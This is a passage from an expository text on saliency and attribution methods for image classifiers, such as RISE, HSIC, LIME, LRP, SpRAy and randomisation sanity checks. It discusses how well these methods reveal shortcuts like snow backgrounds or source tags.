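| Classifier | Fall in score when one pixel is covered | RISE value | Correlation over the four masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,\, x_1+x_2)$, roughly "or" | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$, the average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| $\max(0,\, x_1+x_2-1)$, roughly "and" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

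Occlusion and RISE rank the rules in opposite orders, and the correlation is the same for "or" and "and". A viewer would probably see none of this, because both pixels have equal values in every row. A program that scales each map to its own maximum would draw the same picture for every map except the black one that occlusion gives for "or".

RISE can still be informative about real photographs. ResNet50 labelled a picture of several sheep as both "sheep" and "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. That is a sensible guess, but the map shows only which animal was involved. The idea that its colour was the reason comes from the researchers, who would have to recolour the sheep to test it.

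### Dependence that a correlation misses

Correlation compares averages, so it can miss a patch that affects the score without changing its average. Suppose the score is always 0.5 when patch A is visible. When A is covered, the score is 1 if patch B is visible and 0 if it is not. If B is visible half the time, the average score is 0.5 whether A is visible or covered, so A's correlation with the score is zero, although covering A always changes the score.

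Novello and colleagues replace correlation with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which responds to any difference in how the scores are distributed. Their program draws on-off masks on a 7 by 7 grid, blacks out the "off" patches and records the scores. For each patch it then builds two tables that compare every run with every other. An entry $K_{ij}$ is high if runs $i$ and $j$ both kept the patch or both covered it, and an entry $L_{ij}$ is high if their scores were similar. With $n$ runs, the patch's attribution is

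$$\mathrm{HSIC} \approx \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages from the tables and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is large if runs that treated the patch alike also tended to have similar scores. With suitable measures of similarity and unlimited runs, it is zero only if the patch and the score are independent. However, HSIC is never negative, so a bright patch may have lowered the score.

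HSIC needs far fewer runs than RISE. Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 runs, which took about 1.0 or 1.7 seconds to explain one ResNet50 prediction, compared with 8.4 for RISE. They compared the maps using two tests proposed by Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion test removes the highest-valued pixels first and measures how quickly the class probability falls, while the insertion test adds them to an empty or blurred image and measures how quickly it rises. With 1,536 runs on ResNet50, HSIC did better on deletion (0.105 against 0.114, where lower is better), but RISE did better on insertion (0.554 against 0.481, where higher is better). Novello and colleagues suspect that RISE does better on insertion because its maps are more spread out. If so, the score depends partly on the style of map. Both tests also use partly covered images, as the methods do, so errors caused by the covering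 may go unnoticed.

HSIC can also measure how much two patches matter jointly, by subtracting their separate values from the value for the pair. In a photograph of a puma, the left and right whiskers had a joint value of 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, had a value of 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose such examples by hand and note that not all images have significant interactions. A joint value also doesn't show the kind of interaction. An "or" rule and an "and" rule get the same joint value, because swapping on with off and 0 with 1 turns one rule into the other and leaves the similarities unchanged.

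### What to switch off, and what to put in its place

The results of all these methods depend on the unit they switch on and off. If a single patch contained both pixels of the "or" classifier, covering it would lower the score from 1 to 0, whereas covering either pixel alone leaves the score unchanged. On a zebra's flank, a small square hides one stripe among many, while a large one hides the stripes and part of the outline.

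Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently because scattered changes can swing a network's score for no visible reason, and because the number of possible masks is enormous. Even a grid of 49 cells has about 560 trillion. Other methods, including LIME, switch off superpixels, irregular segments of similar neighbouring pixels. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, object that a superpixel may split one structure or merge several. They argue that the choice of unit is central because a different unit produces a different explanation.

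Their own units are connected light or dark shapes, which a program sorts into eight sizes and six geometric types, such as "circle" and "elongated". The program estimates each shape's contribution by covering shapes in different combinations, then writes a sentence stating, for example, that a large elongated structure supports the class. The labels mean the same in every photograph, so the program can also add up the results over a class. A zebra's stripe might be labelled "elongated", which is closer to a named property than a bright patch is. But the label describes the region the program covered. Covering a dark elongated stripe removes its colour and its contrast with the next stripe as well as its shape, so the classifier may not have responded to elongation at all.

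The program also has to replace the covered region with something. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later version with random pixels. Any replacement produces an image that the classifier was unlikely to meet in training. A grey square on a zebra removes stripes but adds four straight edges, and the score may fall for either reason. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. Blurring creates fewer artificial edges, but they found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the region would seem unimportant. No replacement is neutral, and a viewer who sees only the finished map cannot tell how much of it comes from the covering.

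### An input that matters without carrying the signal

To avoid unnatural images altogether, a researcher can run the classifier on thousands of unaltered inputs and calculate how each input value varies with the output. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, recommend this for classifiers that read brain activity from many sensors. Their simplest example has two inputs,

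$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

Here $z$, the signal that the classifier should recover, is +1 or −1 equally often, and $d$ is an independent disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1. In a brain recording, $d$ might be the heartbeat. In photographs it could be the lighting, which *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also gives as an example. Then $x_1$ would be a pixel on an animal, whose brightness depends on the animal and the lighting, and $x_2$ would be a background pixel, whose brightness depends only on the lighting. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ removes the effect of the lighting. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

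The gradient of the output is (1, −1), so a map of absolute values marks both pixels equally. The correlations with the output over the data set are very different:

$$\mathrm{corr}(x_1, f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\times 1} \approx 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(x_2, f) = 0.$$

Both results are correct. The gradient measures how the output would change if one pixel changed and the other did not, and by that measure the classifier depends on both. The correlation measures whether a pixel's value alone helps predict the output. If $d$ follows a bell curve, guessing $z$ from the sign of $x_1$ would be wrong about 16% of the time, and guessing from $x_2$ alone would be no better than chance, but using both pixels would give no errors.

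Which answer matters depends on what the person wants to do. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. A large weight on a suppressor could lead the surgeon to tissue unrelated to the brain function in question, so the correlation is the better guide. An engineer worried about a broken sensor needs the gradient, because if $x_2$ were stuck at zero, the output would become $z + d$.

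Correlating the output with random masks gives a result closer to the gradient than to the correlation over the data set. For example, an image with $z = 1$ and $d = 1$ has pixels (2, 1). Over its four on-off masks, the correlation with the output is 0.89 for $x_1$ and −0.45 for the suppressor, $x_2$. Over the data set, the suppressor's correlation with the output is zero.

### From weights to patterns

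Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the inputs, and contrast them with a pattern, which describes where the signal appears in the inputs. For a classifier with one linear output, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, f]}{\mathrm{var}(f)},$$

which is (1, 0) in the example. The filter can be even more misleading than it was there. In another of their examples, the best linear classifier gives an uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one, although their correlations with the class are 0.04 and 0.83.

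This calculation suits brain recordings because each sensor stays in the same place on the head. A given pixel may show a zebra in one photograph and the sky in the next, and an image classifier is not linear. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, therefore apply the idea inside the network. Each unit begins by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights are its filter, and they estimate its pattern from the covariance between the inputs and the sum. If a ReLU follows, they estimate separate patterns for positive and negative sums, because the ReLU discards the negative sums and the weights only have to remove disturbances from the positive ones.

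PatternNet runs the backward pass of an ordinary gradient map with the patterns in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution uses the product of the weights and the patterns. In the suppressor example, both maps leave out $x_2$.

Kindermans and colleagues tested their patterns on VGG16. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's inputs and checked how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. In the higher layers, signals estimated from the weights were hardly better than those in random directions, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information about the output. They also replaced small squares of the photographs with their average colour, starting with the highest-valued squares. Confidence fell fastest when PatternAttribution with two patterns per unit ranked the squares, but a version with one pattern did worse than ranking by the weights, so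 the benefit depended on how ReLUs were treated as well as on covariance.

These results support the idea that a network's weights remove disturbances, as they do in the linear example. But PatternAttribution is not the more faithful method for every purpose. If the classifier subtracts a background pixel, a map that leaves out that pixel shows more accurately where the signal is, but less accurately what the classifier uses.

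### Suppressors and watermarks

Haufe's group later used suppressors to test explanation methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* starts from a general form of the two-input example, in which researchers know which input carries the signal. The group proposes that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues review this work in *Feature salience* (2026). They report that popular attribution methods violate this condition in linear classifiers and that studies from 2024 and 2025 extend the finding to non-linear ones.

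One objection to this condition is that, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out, combinations of features can carry information that none of them carries alone. If the label depends only on whether two random black-or-white pixels match, neither pixel alone is associated with the label, but the two together determine it. Suppressors also become informative in combination. On its own, $x_2 = 1$ gives no information about $z$, but with $x_1 = 0$ it implies that $z = -1$. It seems more reasonable to say that a suppressor matters to the classifier for a reason viewers rarely think of than to say that it does not matter.

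Clark and colleagues examined how much attributions depend on what a network has learned about a feature. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of them. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the label. In another, half of each class had it, so it did not help predict the label, though a network might still use it as a suppressor to clean up the part of the animal underneath. A third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the 80/20 version used the watermark to predict the label. They scored 0.92 on similar test images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

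The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. All five gave the watermarked area much more importance when the watermark was present, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the area's relative importance, and whether it had been a clue to the label in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no access to the network.

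Some of the highlights could still be accurate, because an unfamiliar watermark did affect the output of networks trained without watermarks. These networks scored 0.90 on clean test images and 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark. But a viewer who concluded from a highlight that the network had learned to associate watermarks with dogs would be wrong for two of the three kinds of network. The study did not test occlusion, RISE or HSIC, so its results may not apply to them.

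### Features that occur together

A correlation over a data set can also be high for something the classifier does not use. Suppose the suppressor example has a third pixel, $x_3 = z$, which might be a shadow that appears whenever the animal does. The classifier still computes $x_1 - x_2$, so the gradient with respect to the shadow pixel is zero, but that pixel's correlation with the output is 1, higher than the 0.71 of the pixel on the animal. Similarly, if most zebras in a collection stand in dry grass, the grass will correlate with the "zebra" score whether or not the classifier uses it.

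Random masks can separate the effects of such features if the features occupy different patches. The program chooses the masks at random, so nothing else in the photograph varies systematically with them. A reliable correlation between covering a patch and the classifier's score therefore shows that covering the patch changes the score, although the mask's artificial edges may contribute to the effect. If covering the dry grass lowers the "zebra" score, an ecologist still can't conclude that zebras prefer dry grass, because the photographers may have visited in the dry season.

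Masks cannot separate properties that share a patch. Fel describes attribution methods as showing where a model focuses but not what it perceives there, and this limit applies to covered patches as much as to gradients. Covering the zebra's flank removes both the stripes and the outline, so the ecologist still could not show the engineer that the stripes were decisive. She could correlate the score with stripes directly, but someone would first have to choose stripes as the property to test and label each photograph as striped or not.

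## Wolves in snow and horses with a source tag: finding shortcuts by looking at maps

Viewers who cannot tell from a saliency map whether stripes or outline mattered may still notice when the map highlights something other than the animal. This is the strongest argument for having people read maps. Many shortcuts lie outside the object, so their location alone makes them suspicious, and anyone who can recognize a wolf can tell when the map highlights the snow around it instead.

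### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a bad classifier to test whether people would notice its flaw. They picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two using activations from an early layer of Inception, an existing network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

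The researchers explained its predictions with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a photograph into superpixels, makes many copies with a random selection of them greyed out, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of the segments that reproduces these probabilities as closely as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

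$x$ is the original photograph, $z$ is a partly greyed copy, and $f(z)$ is the probability of the class. $z'$ is a list with a 1 for each visible segment and a 0 for each grey one. The weights $w$ are the attributions. The factor $\pi(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, so copies that resemble the photograph count more.

Suppose a photograph has only three segments, the dog, the snow and some trees, and the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 for every copy that shows the snow and 0 for every other copy. A weight of 0.8 for the snow and 0 for the other two segments reproduces all the probabilities, so LIME would highlight the snow alone. For real photographs, the weights only approximate the probabilities. LIME also limits the number of segments with nonzero weights, to ten in one of the paper's examples, so that a person can understand the result.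 The viewer sees the chosen segments with the rest of the photograph in grey.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow or the background.

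No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations. Twelve students had already identified the snow from the two errors, so some of the others might have done so on a second look. But a second look is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 12 to 25.

The students also avoided a difficulty that the ecologist and the engineer had with the zebra. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, so "a bright strip at the bottom" may describe what this classifier used more accurately than "snow". The explanation does not show which it was, and the three people who assessed the students' answers accepted both "snow" and "background". A bright strip and snow are both bad reasons to call an animal a wolf, so a viewer can reject the classifier for relying on the wrong part of the image without knowing which property of that part it used.

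However, the researchers had chosen the ten photographs themselves, including the two most informative ones. In an experiment with text classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues used a program to select documents whose explanations together covered as many of the important words as possible. People picked the better of two classifiers more often with these documents than with randomly selected ones. The same word can appear in many documents, but a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and their paper leaves the selection of photographs as an open problem.

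### The tag in the corner of the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that is not a neural network, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as "horse", "car" and "train".

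The group made its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the classifier, layer by layer, until it has divided the whole score among the pixels. Each unit shares out the amount it has received, called its relevance, in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

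$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

In this rule, $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to that unit, usually the input's activation multiplied by the connecting weight. If two inputs contributed 1 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 2 and 4. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' attributions add up to the class score.

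The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and a unit with a relevance of 1 would pass back 30 and −29. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to microscope images of tissue, uses a version that adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the sum before dividing by it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the two inputs receive about 2.7 and −2.6. These values are more reasonable, but the total relevance is no longer preserved, because they add up to about 0.09 instead of 1.

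For certain horse photographs, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a text tag naming the photograph's source. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the collection's horse photographs and on hardly any others. Test accuracy could not expose the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

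Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the map because they show that the tag changes the output, but without the map nobody would have known to try them. The researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

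Saliency maps worked as their supporters would hope in both the husky study and the horse case. The horse case is more impressive because the image collection had been in use for years without anyone noticing the tags. But it also took a good deal of human work. Somebody had to recognize that a bright corner of the map marked text, know that the text had nothing to do with horses, check how common it was, and think of adding it to a picture of a Ferrari.

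### Sorting thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues say that having experts inspect maps one by one is laborious and costly. They propose spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

SpRAy computes an LRP map for every photograph of interest, such as all those of horses, and reduces the maps to the same small size. It then links similar maps and uses spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. Spectral clustering also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, which indicate how many groups there are. If the maps fell into four groups with no links between them, the first four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not. Real groups overlap, so the analyst looks for a large jump between one eigenvalue and the next.

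The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy then exposed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the reliable one of the two classifiers. The network's maps for "aeroplane" formed clearly separate groups, one with highlights along the border of the image. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

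The aeroplane result is good evidence that grouping the maps helps. But Lapuschkin and colleagues claim too much when they write that SpRAy summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". SpRAy only outputs groups of maps. A person has to look at each group, work out what its maps have in common, and name it, for example "source tag" or "hurdles". A person must also decide whether relying on hurdles is a fault in a horse classifier or is tolerable.

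The program compares the positions of the highlights without identifying what they cover. This is probably why a single shortcut, the tag, produced two groups. The tag would end up in different places once the program had resized upright and wide photographs to the same shape. Conversely, if a classifier's "zebra" score depended on stripes in some photographs and on outline in others, the highlights might fall on the flank every time and the maps might form a single group.

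*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a later extension, also relies on visual inspection. It notes that the original analysts read the group structure off the eigenvalues by hand. Its own version plots each map as a point on a plane, with similar maps close together, for people to inspect further.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on handwritten digits, after colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The maps for "0" split into two clear groups, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape. So SpRAy can separate a shortcut that has no separate location in the image, at least when the colour affects the maps strongly enough. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had added the red themselves and knew how to interpret the two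 groups. They also warn that looking at maps for individual predictions cannot establish that a classifier consistently avoids shortcuts.

### Dogs on the wrong background

Success stories do not show how often people look at a map and miss the fault. To measure this, researchers need classifiers with known faults and participants who have no particular reason to look for them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) set up such a test in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

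They first checked whether the maps were good enough. They pasted all the birds in a training set onto skies and all the dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted empty skies and empty forests into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They then applied 15 attribution methods, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and PatternNet, and compared the resulting maps with two reference maps. For this they used a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

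One reference was an ideal map with all its weight on the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The researchers made the second reference by weighting this ideal map by each method's own map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second reference. One variant of SmoothGrad scored highest against the second reference and almost lowest against the first, so the scores depend heavily on the reference. Most of the maps still passed in the sense that they marked the background.

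In the human part of the study, the researchers trained classifiers on ten breeds of dog and recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience of machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One classifier was normal. Another had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. Participants saw its results on photographs with the same pairing of breeds and backgrounds. The table gives the average ratings.

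| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty classifier much lower than the normal one when shown plain gradients or SmoothGrad, but slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients. For all three methods, most participants said the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Adebayo and colleagues still describe the participants as unsure, because some recommended the classifier anyway and the group as a whole did not reject it decisively.

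People were more decisive about classifiers with other faults, such as one trained on random labels, but they relied mainly on the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong. A classifier that uses a shortcut predicts correctly as long as the shortcut is present, so people can't detect the fault from its predictions and would benefit most from a map.

The study had no group that saw the predictions without maps, so some of the suspicion may have come from the photographs, in which every Chihuahua had a blue sky behind it. The participants also had to decide whether the classifier was good enough to sell, whereas in the husky study Ribeiro and colleagues asked students how a classifier worked. A person could see that the highlights lay on the canyon and still not know how much that should count against a classifier that had labelled every beagle correctly.

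### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

A developer examining a new classifier usually doesn't know whether it relies on a shortcut, or which one to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it depends on a hospital's tag.

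The researchers used X-rays of hands, which a classifier sorts into five stages of bone age, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then tested whether each network had learned to rely on this signal by adding it to new images that the network had not assigned to that class. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class, they counted the network as relying on the signal. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

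The researchers asked whether a map marks the signal when the network relies on it and leaves it unmarked when the network does not. The table shows how closely the maps resembled an ideal map with only the signal highlighted. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

| Images and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
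|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag, network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag, normal network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands, blur, network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Dogs, tag, network relies on it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag, normal network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs, blur, network relies on it | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

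The maps mark the tag whether or not the network relies on it. For dogs, the plain gradient even matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network. An engineer who noticed a bright hospital tag could therefore reject a sound classifier. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps also highlighted watermarks for networks that had never seen one in training. The horse classifier's bright corner did reflect a real fault, but proving it required the Ferrari test.

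The engineer may also have only images without the tag. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and faulty networks on clean images, reasoning that similar maps would give her no cause for concern. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps did not reliably expose the fault, which may be right, although by their own scale the three lower values mean that the maps differed considerably. But the engineer has only one network, and without a normal one to compare it with, she cannot tell which features of its maps are odd. The maps of two normal networks might differ as well.

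*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation detects shortcuts that the user does not know about, and its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective. This is consistent with the difficulty people have, because an automatic test could use a measurable difference between the explanations of sound and faulty networks even if no viewer would notice it in a single map.

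In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from the concept method TCAV, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions.

Among people who were not warned, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but no group rejected the classifier. Among people shown SmoothGrad maps, the medians were 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the faulty one, with or without the warning. The faulty classifier's median fell to 2 only among warned participants who saw TCAV scores. TCAV tests concepts that somebody has named in advance, so its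 list of scores can include one for the suspected shortcut. When the researchers left the shortcut off the list, the scores for the other concepts did not indicate a problem.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the 25 out of 27 students who identified the snow, but Adebayo and colleagues' advice to practitioners suggests an explanation. They write that to confirm a shortcut with a saliency map, a person needs images that contain the suspected signal and must produce the map for the class associated with it. Ribeiro and colleagues had met both conditions for their students by including snowy photographs with explanations for "wolf". LIME also showed the students actual pieces of snow, which are easier to recognise than scattered bright pixels.

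### Tags, blur and tint

People spot a tag easily because it sits alone in a small area, well away from the bones or the horse, so nothing else could explain a bright patch there. The tag also consists of letters, which viewers immediately recognise as something people added.

A blurred background also has a location, but according to the table, the maps hardly highlight it. Even if they did, the viewer might blame the grass or the colour of the wall, because the blur covers everything behind the dog. The maps may miss blur because many of them follow edges in the photograph, as Clark and colleagues found, and blurring removes edges. Size does not seem to be the main problem, since the skies and bamboo forests of the 2020 study also filled the background and the maps marked those quite well. The figures for blur need some caution, however, because an appendix to the 2022 study lists another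 comparison with the ideal map in which blur on hand X-rays scores between 0.49 and 0.92, and it does not explain the difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that switching segments on and off cannot explain a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which covers the whole picture. If a sepia photograph has 50 segments of equal size, and the score equals the share of the picture with this tone, each segment gets a weight of one fiftieth. A complete map would then be evenly coloured and would look as if it contained no information. If LIME could show only ten segments, it would have to pick them more or less at random, and a viewer might invent a reason why those ten mattered.

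The ecologist could have this problem in her own collection. If most of her hyena photographs came from the night cameras, the classifier might use the grey tone of infrared images as a shortcut for "hyena". LIME would cover segments of an already grey picture with more grey, and its map would probably highlight the hyena, since the picture contains little else. She could discover the shortcut most simply by giving the classifier a night photograph of a zebra, but she would think to do this only if she already suspected the tone.

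Finding candidates automatically has similar limits. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts to test. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### How many maps a developer looks at

A developer can miss even a visible shortcut by opening the wrong photographs. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners search for faults in image classifiers, using a prototype tool they had developed with practitioners. They observed no standard procedure. Practitioners mixed visual and textual explanations, and moved between specific queries and free exploration in their own order. Balayn and colleagues conclude that developers need interfaces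 that offer several kinds of explanation and guide the search.

Without such guidance, each developer decides which images to open and when to stop, and may stop before finding the shortcut. About one in five of the horse photographs had a source tag, so a developer who opened three at random would have a 51% chance of seeing no tag, because $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. The chance is 33% with five photographs and 11% with ten. Many of the maps without a tag would highlight a horse and rider, which is accurate for those photographs and gives the developer no reason to continue.

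Finding a rarer shortcut requires looking at many more maps. If only one photograph in a hundred contained the tag, the developer would have to open about 300 maps for a 95% chance of including at least one tagged photograph, and would then have to notice it among the rest.

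## The randomised network: maps that look right for the wrong model

In the experiments on shortcuts, some maps marked a hospital tag or a watermark whether or not the network relied on it. A map may therefore depend more on the photograph than on the network it is supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and then redrawing its maps. If the map of a zebra looks the same once the network can no longer recognise zebras, the map cannot have explained how the network recognised them.

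### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues randomise the layers one by one, starting with the top layer, which computes the class scores, and draw a new map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. In a variation, they randomised only one layer. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or small pictures of clothes.

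In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

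They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and correlates the two rankings, once with signed values and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages and variation of the two maps within small windows. The fourth, HOG, compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. All four measures were about zero when the researchers compared gradient maps with pure noise, so a high value does indicate a resemblance.

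### Maps that changed and maps that did not

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, and also when the labels were. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce the crispest pictures, showed practically no change at any stage of the randomisation in any of the networks. In one example, the guided backpropagation map of a network trained to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with entirely random weights.

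With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps looked different, but they still marked most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass their tests and that the two guided methods fail. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps from the randomised Inception network were about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's were.

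In a test on a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the researchers could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after randomising several blocks of the network. The maps also strongly resembled the originals as measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. Yet the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the attributions had become unrelated to the original ones.

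Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map, produced from a network trained on random labels, for a legitimate explanation. They did not test this on analysts. They based the warning on their own inspection of the maps and on measures that only approximate what people see, but readers can check it by looking at the pictures of the junco.

### How the photograph gets into the map

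Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and only the gradient depends on the network. Suppose eight pixels in a row across a zebra's flank alternate between black (value 0) and white (value 1). Every black pixel then gets an attribution of zero from any network. The table gives invented attributions for a trained network and a randomised one.

| Network | First white pixel | Second | Third | Fourth | Each black pixel |
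|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Randomised | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

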